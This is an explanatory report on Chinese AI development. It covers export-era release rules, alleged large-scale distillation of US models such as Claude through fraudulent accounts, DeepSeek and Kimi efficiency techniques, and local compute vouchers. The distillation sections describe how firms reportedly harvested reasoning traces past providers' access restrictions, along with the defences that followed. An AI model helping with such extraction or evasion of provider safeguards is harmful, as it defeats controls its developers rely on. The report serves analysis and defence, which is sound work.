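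The registration rule did not stop the leading developers. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Webster suggests that one reason for Beijing's patience is that Chinese models trail American ones, so officials may expect the United States to run into new dangers first, leaving them time to block the next Chinese release.

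By December some companies were voluntarily restricting their model releases. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek had adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax said that its new M4 model had broken published encryption schemes and found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted some of the model's abilities in the public version and planned to offer them only to selected research institutions in China.

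## Training on the outputs of closed US models

The strongest American models are closed, so Chinese developers cannot download and adapt them as Cui and colleagues adapted Llama, but they can collect the models' answers and train their own models on them. US developers' terms of service forbid customers from doing this to build a competing product, and Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In 2026, Anthropic and then three US government agencies accused several of China's leading developers of training on US models' answers on a very large scale.

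### Matching probabilities and copying answers

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term distillation to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. In its original, technical sense, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. At each position in the text, training reduces this loss:

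L = −Σ p(v) × ln q(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, where p(v) is the teacher's probability for the token and q(v) is the student's. The loss is lowest when q(v) equals p(v) for every token.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.90, Sydney 0.08 and Melbourne 0.02, while the student gives them 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10:

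L = −(0.90 × ln 0.50 + 0.08 × ln 0.40 + 0.02 × ln 0.10) ≈ 0.74

A perfect copy of the teacher would have a loss of 0.38. The student can learn from this one example that Canberra is the most likely answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

An outside customer cannot train a model this way because closed models do not provide the full set of probabilities. The customer gets only the text, in which the teacher has already chosen one token at each position. Training on that text is ordinary fine-tuning. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, write its loss as the sum of −ln q over the tokens in the teacher's answer. If the answer is Canberra, the loss for that token is:

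L = −ln 0.50 ≈ 0.69

This contains no information about Sydney or Melbourne. If the customer asked the same question thousands of times, Sydney would appear in about 8 per cent of the answers and the average loss would again be 0.74, but the customer would have to pay for every answer.

### What the student saves

A student model learns much more from a teacher model's written reasoning than from its final answers. Allouah and colleagues used a set of school mathematics problems, one of which asks how far Jack drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The answer alone, 999,000, does little to help a model that cannot work it out. The reasoning breaks the problem into easy steps. A year has three four-month periods, so Jack drives 111,000 miles a year, or 999,000 miles in nine years.

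The student in this experiment was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. It solved 0.76 per cent of the problems before training, 3.43 per cent after training on final answers alone, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on reasoning from frontier models. The starting score is so low that the model was probably not attempting proper solutions, so part of the gain may come from learning how to set out a solution.

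A teacher model also saves the student the work of finding good solutions. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt is 5,000 tokens long. It has to write about 500,000 tokens to find one correct solution, which takes a million operations per parameter at two operations per parameter for each token. Training on that solution takes only another 30,000 operations per parameter. If a US model supplies the solution, the Chinese developer uses its own chips only for the training, and the search runs on chips in the US company's data centres. Interconnects argues that buying answers is one of the few ways for a company that is short of chips but not of money to get more compute.

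The developer must still pretrain its model, and distillation does not reduce the computation this takes. Fine-tuning a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 on 100 billion tokens of a teacher model's output would add about 2.2 × 10²² operations, less than 1 per cent of the computation used to pretrain V3.

A weak base model also limits what the student can learn. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the Qwen models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's answers. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9 per cent on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, it scored 33.8 per cent, against 71.5 for R1 and 25 for guessing.

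Reinforcement learning is also hard to replace with another model's outputs. Interconnects points out that the model has to learn from its own attempts, and that generating them takes most of the computing. A teacher model can help by grading the attempts. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, counts this as distillation in the broader modern sense.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. DeepSeek collected Claude's reasoning, had Claude grade answers, and asked for harmless replies to politically sensitive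 questions, probably to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. That is consistent with collecting training data, although any heavy user might switch quickly to a better model.

OpenAI made a similar complaint the same month, telling the House of Representatives' China committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to harvest outputs from its models, according to Just Security.

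In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave much larger figures. All the counts in the table are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
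| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

The figures cannot be meaningfully added together because they cover different periods and some overlap with earlier disclosures. In June, for example, Anthropic had already attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba for the six weeks to 5 June. But DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February count, so either DeepSeek used Claude far more or Anthropic got much better at detecting that use.

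The counts measure use of Claude, only part of which produced training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's replies as their models' work. It says both companies collected such exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help write its research software.

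### The agencies' advisory

On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a stronger claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the AI strategy of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and that the Chinese government probably knew. According to the agencies, the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024.

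The agencies judge distillation to be the core of a company's work from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from US models would be a tiny part of the data, although they could matter a great deal in post-training. To establish their claim, the agencies would need to compare the company's models with what it could have built without US outputs.

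Some of the advisory's details also look wrong. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025 and Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until that September, so these US models could have contributed only to later DeepSeek models. The error is a reason to be careful with the advisory's other lists, though it does not clear DeepSeek.

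The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That amount is unknown.

### Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies.

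The ministry is right that American companies also train on Chinese models' answers. Nvidia, for example, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on answers from R1. But DeepSeek's licence allows other companies to train on R1's answers, while Anthropic's terms do not allow this for its models. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper from the US think tank Special Competitive Studies Project, treats permission as the key distinction. The ministry's point therefore does not answer the accusation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts.

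*ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, forbade researchers to train on competitors' outputs, years before Washington threatened sanctions over the practice. Zhang accepted slower progress as a result, and several smaller Chinese companies have since overtaken ByteDance's models. Stan calls ByteDance the only major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic has not accused, but Anthropic's February and September accounts don't mention Tencent or Baidu either.

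### What outsiders can check

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, some of which offer similar models for a fraction of the price. It also supports chip controls and used the February accusations to argue for them. If Chinese progress depends on copying US models, it is poor evidence that the controls have failed. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the controls should limit distillation too.

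The accusations drew little sympathy online. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that Anthropic had agreed five months earlier to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against the three Chinese companies, so they could not challenge its evidence in court.

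Anthropic's counts may be right, but only Anthropic and the accused companies can see the traffic. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, matching observations by other firms. It has not published the underlying records. The Special Competitive Studies Project, which is sympathetic to the accusations, still describes the figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

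There is better public evidence that Chinese researchers want to distil US models. The Jamestown Foundation found Chinese papers describing deliberate efforts to distil the step-by-step reasoning of frontier models, many of them by researchers linked to the military, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Cui and colleagues openly used ChatGPT's answers as training data in 2023. These papers show that people in China use the technique, but they provide little evidence of how DeepSeek or Alibaba trained a particular model.

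Researchers may eventually be able to detect distillation by testing the models themselves. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some small Llama models on reasoning from a Qwen model and others only on reference answers. They measured how well a suspect model predicted the Qwen model's reasoning and compared its score with those of the two groups. The test identified every distilled model at a significance level of 2 per cent, which means it should wrongly flag about one independent model in 50. Such a test would be easier to run on Chinese models with open weights, because anyone can compute the probabilities they assign to a text. But Chen and Du tested only small models with a single known teacher. A commercial model may have learned from several teachers, and from web pages that contain those teachers' answers.

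### How much distillation contributes

Estimates of how much distillation contributes vary by skill. Epoch AI's comparison of Qwen models before and after distillation from R1 suggests that distillation can replace several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Distillation can therefore save a lot of compute for a developer that cares about one narrow skill, but much less for one that needs a model to be good at everything.

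Epoch AI uses two rougher comparisons to estimate how much distillation helps with general ability. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but other methods also contributed, so sixfold is an upper limit on the reduction from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

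Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. On this estimate, distillation makes up for some of the two Chinese companies' disadvantage but leaves a substantial part of it.

Interconnects was more sceptical in February. It assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for MiniMax and Moonshot together, far more than the roughly 20 billion used to fine-tune Olmo 3. But it still doubted that distillation was a crucial factor, partly because a stronger model's outputs sometimes make the model trained on them worse, and finding out which outputs help takes research. It expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect.

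The September counts weaken that argument. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, at least a tenth of the data used to pretrain V3. The true amount could be much smaller if the exchanges were short, and nobody outside Alibaba knows how much of the data went into training. But the Chinese companies were paying for access and taking considerable risks to get it, so they evidently thought the data was worth having.

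ByteDance's experience also suggests that distillation helps Chinese companies keep up. If the reported ban was real and effective, a company with far more chips than most of its Chinese rivals fell behind some of them without distillation. But this is a single case, and ByteDance may have fallen behind for other reasons.

Test scores may exaggerate what distillation achieves. In a memorandum of 23 April, the White House argued that distilled models appear to match the originals "on select benchmarks" but do not match their full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true and gave the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example. A distilled model can outperform the original if its developer adds good training of its own. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet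 model was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because it had learned from Opus.

Public evidence suggests that distillation has contributed substantially to Chinese models, especially in programming, reasoning and the use of software tools. But there isn't enough evidence to call it the core of Chinese development, as the agencies do. The companies they name also pretrain their own base models and run their own reinforcement learning, which together use most of the computing.

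### Tighter access since September 2026

US developers have concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning because it makes the best training data. Anthropic tested this by distilling Claude Opus 4.8. A student model trained on Opus's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Summarising the reasoning makes the data less valuable but preserves much of its value. The results do not show how much the student gained from Opus in total, because they do not include its score before training.

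On 12 October, Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new safeguards had reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99 per cent, which it called early evidence. Quotations in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) show that the figure refers to reasoning tokens, so distillers may still be collecting ordinary answers. The figure also cannot include extraction that Anthropic did not detect.

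Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which 许 reports was a meaningful loss of revenue. Other developers would also lose revenue by blocking distillers, so they have a financial reason to tolerate them. Anthropic urged these developers to act too, because a company that loses access to Claude's reasoning can turn to a less protected model.

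OpenAI described its own measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on 20 November. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that honest customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

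In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be placed on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies.

Despite the new safeguards, Chinese developers can keep training on the reasoning they collected before the autumn. Any effect of the safeguards should therefore appear first in models they release in 2027. If distillation matters as much as the agencies believe, those models should fall further behind the American ones.

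## How Chinese developers reduce the compute they need

Developers with a limited supply of chips can design models that need less computation to train and run. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented Chinese example, because DeepSeek published the model's weights and a detailed account of its training. The company's engineers reduced the arithmetic needed for each token, the memory needed for long texts, the precision of the numbers used in calculations, and the time chips sat idle until other chips finished.

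### Fewer parameters for each token

Most of V3's 671 billion parameters sit in small networks called experts. Nearly every layer has 257 of them, with about 44 million parameters each, according to *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). One expert processes every token. For each token, a small component called a router also scores the other 256 and picks the eight highest-scoring experts.

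In each expert layer, a token passes through nine experts, which together have 396 million of the layer's 11.3 billion expert parameters. The first three layers have no experts, and the ordinary network in each also has 396 million parameters. An expert layer thus takes about as much computation as an ordinary one but has nearly 29 times as many parameters to store what the model learns.

The mixture-of-experts design eases the shortage of arithmetic capacity, which US rules measure as total processing performance. It does not save memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the eight H800s in a server can hold.

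The router can also create a bottleneck by sending most tokens to a few experts, which overloads some chips and leaves others idle. Earlier designs penalised the model for uneven routing, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score, lowering it after a training step if the expert was overloaded and raising it if the expert was underused.

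### A smaller memory for long texts

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. For each earlier token, it stores a "key", which it uses to calculate how relevant the token is, and a "value", which holds the information to retrieve. V3 has 128 attention heads, which search the text in parallel. If each head stored its own key and value of 128 numbers each, the model would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers.

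DeepSeek's V3 model compresses the attention keys and values for each token into 576 numbers per layer, which all the heads share. At two bytes per number, the stored keys and values for a 128,000-token text shrink from about 512 gigabytes to 9. An H800 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. DeepSeek reports that the compressed version performs about as well as standard attention.

Most of this saving comes at inference, when one chip can serve more users at once and reads less data for each new token. The saving should be especially useful on Huawei's chips, because export controls have made high-bandwidth memory scarce in China.

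### Shorter numbers

Developers usually trained large models with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 can process twice as fast in theory. This gets more useful work from a chip with a given TPP. The shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to send.

An 8-bit format covers only a narrow range of sizes, so software rescales numbers to fit. If thousands of numbers share one scale, a single very large one pushes the rest towards zero, where they lose precision. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes how DeepSeek used a separate scale for each group of 128 numbers passing between layers and for each 128-by-128 block of weights.

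The H800 also rounded too much when it added up the products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek therefore had the chip move its running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 products. DeepSeek tested the whole method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the loss with 16-bit training.

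### Calculating while data travels

DeepSeek spread the experts in each layer across 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to the chips holding their experts and back. Without further changes, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating. DeepSeek therefore wrote a schedule called DualPipe, in which each chip calculates on one batch of text while the data for another is in transit. This uses 20 of the H800's 132 processing units for communication instead of calculation. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts in at most four servers.

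This eases the problem of slow connections, though only some of them were slow because of export controls. The H800 had slower links between chips in the same server. Links between servers ran at 50 gigabytes per second, as fast as those in many H100 clusters, so much of this work would have helped an American developer too.

DeepSeek dealt with the slower links inside each server by avoiding tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each matrix across several chips, which must then constantly exchange results. Without it, the company had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them.

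### The speed and cost of V3's training run

V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule of thumb, and DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for it. The average speed of each H800 was therefore:

(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 340 trillion operations per second

That speed is about 35 per cent of the chip's theoretical maximum for 16-bit numbers, or 17 per cent of the maximum for 8-bit ones, which is believable for a large training run. Some analysts have doubted DeepSeek's figures. Outsiders can check the number of parameters in the published weights, but not the number of training tokens.

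*Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.84 million H100 hours to train and judges its performance comparable to V3's or worse. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so each of its chips also averaged about 340 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek therefore needed less than a tenth of the chip-hours almost entirely because V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion. The 8-bit numbers and the overlapping schedule helped DeepSeek match Meta's speed per chip despite slower links between chips and a model that needs more communication.

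DeepSeek calculated its widely cited training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours, including post-training, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This is an estimate of the cost of renting chips for one successful run, so it excludes earlier experiments, salaries, data and the price of buying the chips.

Those experiments could easily have cost more than the run. If V3's final run took up a share of research computing similar to what Epoch AI estimates for Z.ai and MiniMax, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $45 million.

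Comparisons with American models often calculate the costs in different ways. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $170 million for training the large Llama 3.1 model, about 30 times DeepSeek's figure for V3. At $2 per chip-hour, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million, or 11 times DeepSeek's figure. Much of the apparent gap comes from different assumptions about the price of computing.

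### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek kept V3's mixture-of-experts design for its V4 models in 2026 and concentrated on reducing the compute needed for long texts. Standard attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. This adds up to a lot of computation for reasoning models and AI agents, which can produce hundreds of thousands of tokens on one task.

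V4 uses two kinds of attention layer. One merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into a single entry and reads only the most relevant entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry but reads all the entries. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the operations per token that the earlier V3.2 needs, and 10 per cent of the memory for keys and values. For the smaller V4-Flash, the figures are 10 and 7 per cent. The savings are much smaller for short questions, where attention accounts for little of the computation.

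The table shows how the designs compare. The last column applies the rule of thumb, which leaves out most of the work of attention.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Pretraining tokens | Pretraining operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
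| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | not disclosed | – |

V4-Flash took about a quarter less pretraining computation than V3. Its base model still beat V3.2's on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4*. But DeepSeek also used its better methods to make a larger model, V4-Pro, which took about three times as much computation as V3.

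DeepSeek also stores V4's experts as 4-bit numbers, which take half the memory of 8-bit numbers. Current chips do not calculate any faster with 4-bit numbers, but DeepSeek expects that future chips could be a third more efficient with them. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes later training of the V4 models on Huawei hardware, but this was only post-training.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has more than twice as many active parameters as V4-Pro, and each token uses 16 of the 896 routed experts in a layer. *Kimi K3* (2026), the company's technical report, gives K3 about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, so a model built with K3's methods should predict text as well as K2 with about 40 per cent of the training computation. The figure comes from curves Moonshot fitted to its own training runs and combines the effects of the design, the data and the training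 recipe.

Three-quarters of K3's attention layers use Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size table of 128 by 128 numbers per head. For each new token, the layer scales down the table's older contents, removes what is already stored under the token's key and writes in the new value. Because the table doesn't grow, the layer does the same amount of computation for each token, however long the text is.

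Such a small table cannot preserve every detail of a long text, so K3 keeps ordinary attention, with DeepSeek's compression, in the remaining layers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) counts 69 layers of the new kind and 24 with ordinary attention in the published model. codepointer calculates in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that a million-token text takes about 28 gigabytes of memory, compared with 107 if all 93 layers used DeepSeek's method. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3's design needs more memory than DeepSeek's method would, because the tables take up the same space however short the text is.

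Moonshot also reduced communication between chips by halving the width of the data K3 sends to the experts. The training software copies overloaded experts onto less busy chips, so every chip processes the same number of tokens at each step and none has to wait for a busier one. According to codepointer, Moonshot kept reinforcement learning on million-token tasks within a few hundred chips, partly because the fixed tables save so much memory.

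The total compute used to train Kimi K3 is unknown. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练* notes that Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips, the number of training tokens or the chip-hours for the main pretraining run. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2, its pretraining took about 1 × 10²⁵ operations, and if it was trained on as many as V4-Pro, about 2 × 10²⁵. These estimates are three to seven times K2's total, so on either estimate Moonshot increased its compute by more than the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency.

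Moonshot may have trained K3 on advanced chips rather than making do with inferior ones. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300, a top Blackwell chip, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) described a Bloomberg report on a deal for 32 servers with another banned Blackwell chip. Moonshot disputes the documents. 华尔街见闻's article assumes that the company had thousands of older Hopper chips but no large Blackwell systems. Without knowing the hardware, outsiders cannot tell how much of K3's performance came from efficient methods and how much from better chips.

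### What users paid

In January 2025, DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, its reasoning model built on V3, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. Prices include profit margins, so the companies' costs probably differed by less than their prices did.

K3 did not offer the same kind of savings. Taboga compares the cost of running several models on the same large set of tests, so the comparison accounts for the number of tokens each model generates.

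| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the tests | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

K3 cost half as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but running the tests cost only 29 per cent less because K3 wrote long answers, totalling about 130 million tokens, roughly twice the median for the models tested. It was also the slowest of the models that Taboga compared, while Z.ai's less capable GLM-5.2 was much faster and cheaper.

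K3 is also hard to host. Even at 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than an eight-chip H200 server can hold. In its launch announcement (Kimi, 2026), Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 chips to run the model. Three days after the launch, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

### Whether scarcity caused the savings

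Many commentators credit the chip controls with forcing Chinese engineers to be inventive. DeepSeek's work on V3 is some evidence for this. It wrote low-level instructions for the H800 and rearranged its training to suit the chip's slow connections to other chips. 吕 (2026) reports in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* that Moonshot likewise published attention code that processes prompts 1.7 to 2.2 times as fast as a standard version on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. A company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to do either.

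The larger savings come from techniques that US companies also developed or adopted. Google researchers were building language models with mixtures of experts by 2017, long before the export controls, and V3's advantage over Llama in chip-hours comes almost entirely from that design. Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100 for all its customers and announced that its Blackwell chips would support scales for small groups of numbers, an idea similar to DeepSeek's. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, were also mixtures of experts, with expert weights in the same 4-bit format that K3 later used. OpenAI had far more chips than DeepSeek or Moonshot, but it also saves money by using fewer chip-hours.

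Chinese and US developers borrow methods from each other. Kimi Delta Attention extends a technique from researchers at MIT and Nvidia, and both DeepSeek and Moonshot train with versions of Muon, an algorithm that researchers in the United States published in 2024. Chinese developers also borrow from one another. K3 uses DeepSeek's attention compression and a refined version of DeepSeek's method for balancing experts, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

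Other developers can adopt what the Chinese companies publish. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares Moonshot's attention method with the one in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters. Moonshot's method raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and the model's developers adopted it. In the United States, *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) cites DeepSeek's V2, V3 and V4 reports, and *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites Moonshot's report on K3. The citations show that American developers read this work, but not how much of it they use.

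A shortage of chips can also slow research into efficiency. Developers find better methods by running experiments, which used most of the chip-hours spent developing the American model Olmo 3. A company with few chips has a stronger reason to look for savings but can test fewer ideas. Export controls probably influenced which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, but there is little evidence that they caused the main advances, since no one can observe what the company would have invented with unlimited H100s.

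A chip disadvantage remains when both sides use the same efficient methods. Suppose an American company has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one, and both adopt methods that make each operation 2.5 times as effective. The ratio is still ten to one. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured, each company's loss falls by about 4.5 per cent, and the American model stays ahead by the same proportion. A Chinese developer narrows the gap only while it has a method that its rivals lack, and publishing the method shortens that time. The leading American laboratories publish much less about their methods, so Chinese developers cannot copy them as freely.

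Better methods make each chip more valuable, and developers have responded by wanting more chips. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January 2025, when investors feared that R1 would reduce demand for chips. Taboga finds that demand did not decline over the next eighteen months. Within two weeks of launching K3, Moonshot was reportedly planning a much larger K4 and looking for more Blackwell chips to train it (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*).

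## How cities and provinces support AI firms

Better methods reduce the computing power a developer needs, and Chinese local governments help pay for the rest. Their best-known tool is the compute voucher, which covers part of a firm's bill for renting chips. Cities and provinces also invest in AI firms, buy from them and build data centres. Most of these programmes suit small and medium-sized firms that adapt or use existing models. Few offer enough money to make much difference to a firm building a frontier model.

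### Central aims and local money

The central government sets the direction. Its current plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, urges nearly every industry to adopt AI between 2025 and 2035 and calls for more data, computing and talent. The central government also set up a national AI fund in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and it offers a "smart voucher" that firms can claim on top of local ones.

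Cheng and Lim found in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (2025) that local governments still provide most direct financial support. Superiors judge local officials partly on growth and technological upgrading, so a thriving AI industry can help an official's career. Local governments also compete for national titles such as "AI pilot zone", which can bring looser rules and sometimes extra funds.

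Several levels of government may contribute to the same subsidy. In its 2025 draft *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, Zhejiang province encourages its cities to issue compute vouchers and promises some provincial money. Wenzhou, a city in Zhejiang, sets general rates in 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025) and leaves the payments to its districts. The Guangdong Provincial Government's *Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set targets for computing capacity but no voucher rate. Baiyun, a district of Guangdong's capital, Guangzhou, set its own rate, announced in *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026).

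Cities seem to have tried vouchers before the central government promoted them. Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* dates the policy to December 2024 but reports that Chengdu started its programme in 2023. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas* reports that the central government began encouraging vouchers in guidance that followed a December 2023 meeting.

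### A voucher from application to payment

Compute vouchers usually work as refunds. The Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area, an industrial zone known as E-Town, explains its scheme in the guide *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (北京经济技术开发区, 2026). An applicant must operate inside the zone and have a clean legal record for the past three years. It must rent the chips from a supplier with which it has no ownership or other close ties, and use them to train or run models. Only GPU charges qualify, so the firm pays for storage and networking itself.

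If such a firm spends 10 million yuan renting GPUs between January and June 2026, it can apply between 31 August and 20 September, with its contract, tax invoices, proof of payment, audited accounts and a usage statement stamped by the supplier. One office checks that the papers are complete. Another examines the claim, consults a panel of experts and sends in outside auditors. E-Town then publishes the names of successful applicants and pays them if nobody objects. The firm receives at most 3 million yuan, 30 per cent of what it spent, more than eight months after it began renting. E-Town budgets 100 million yuan a year and pays up to 20 million to any one firm, so five claims at that limit could use up the budget.

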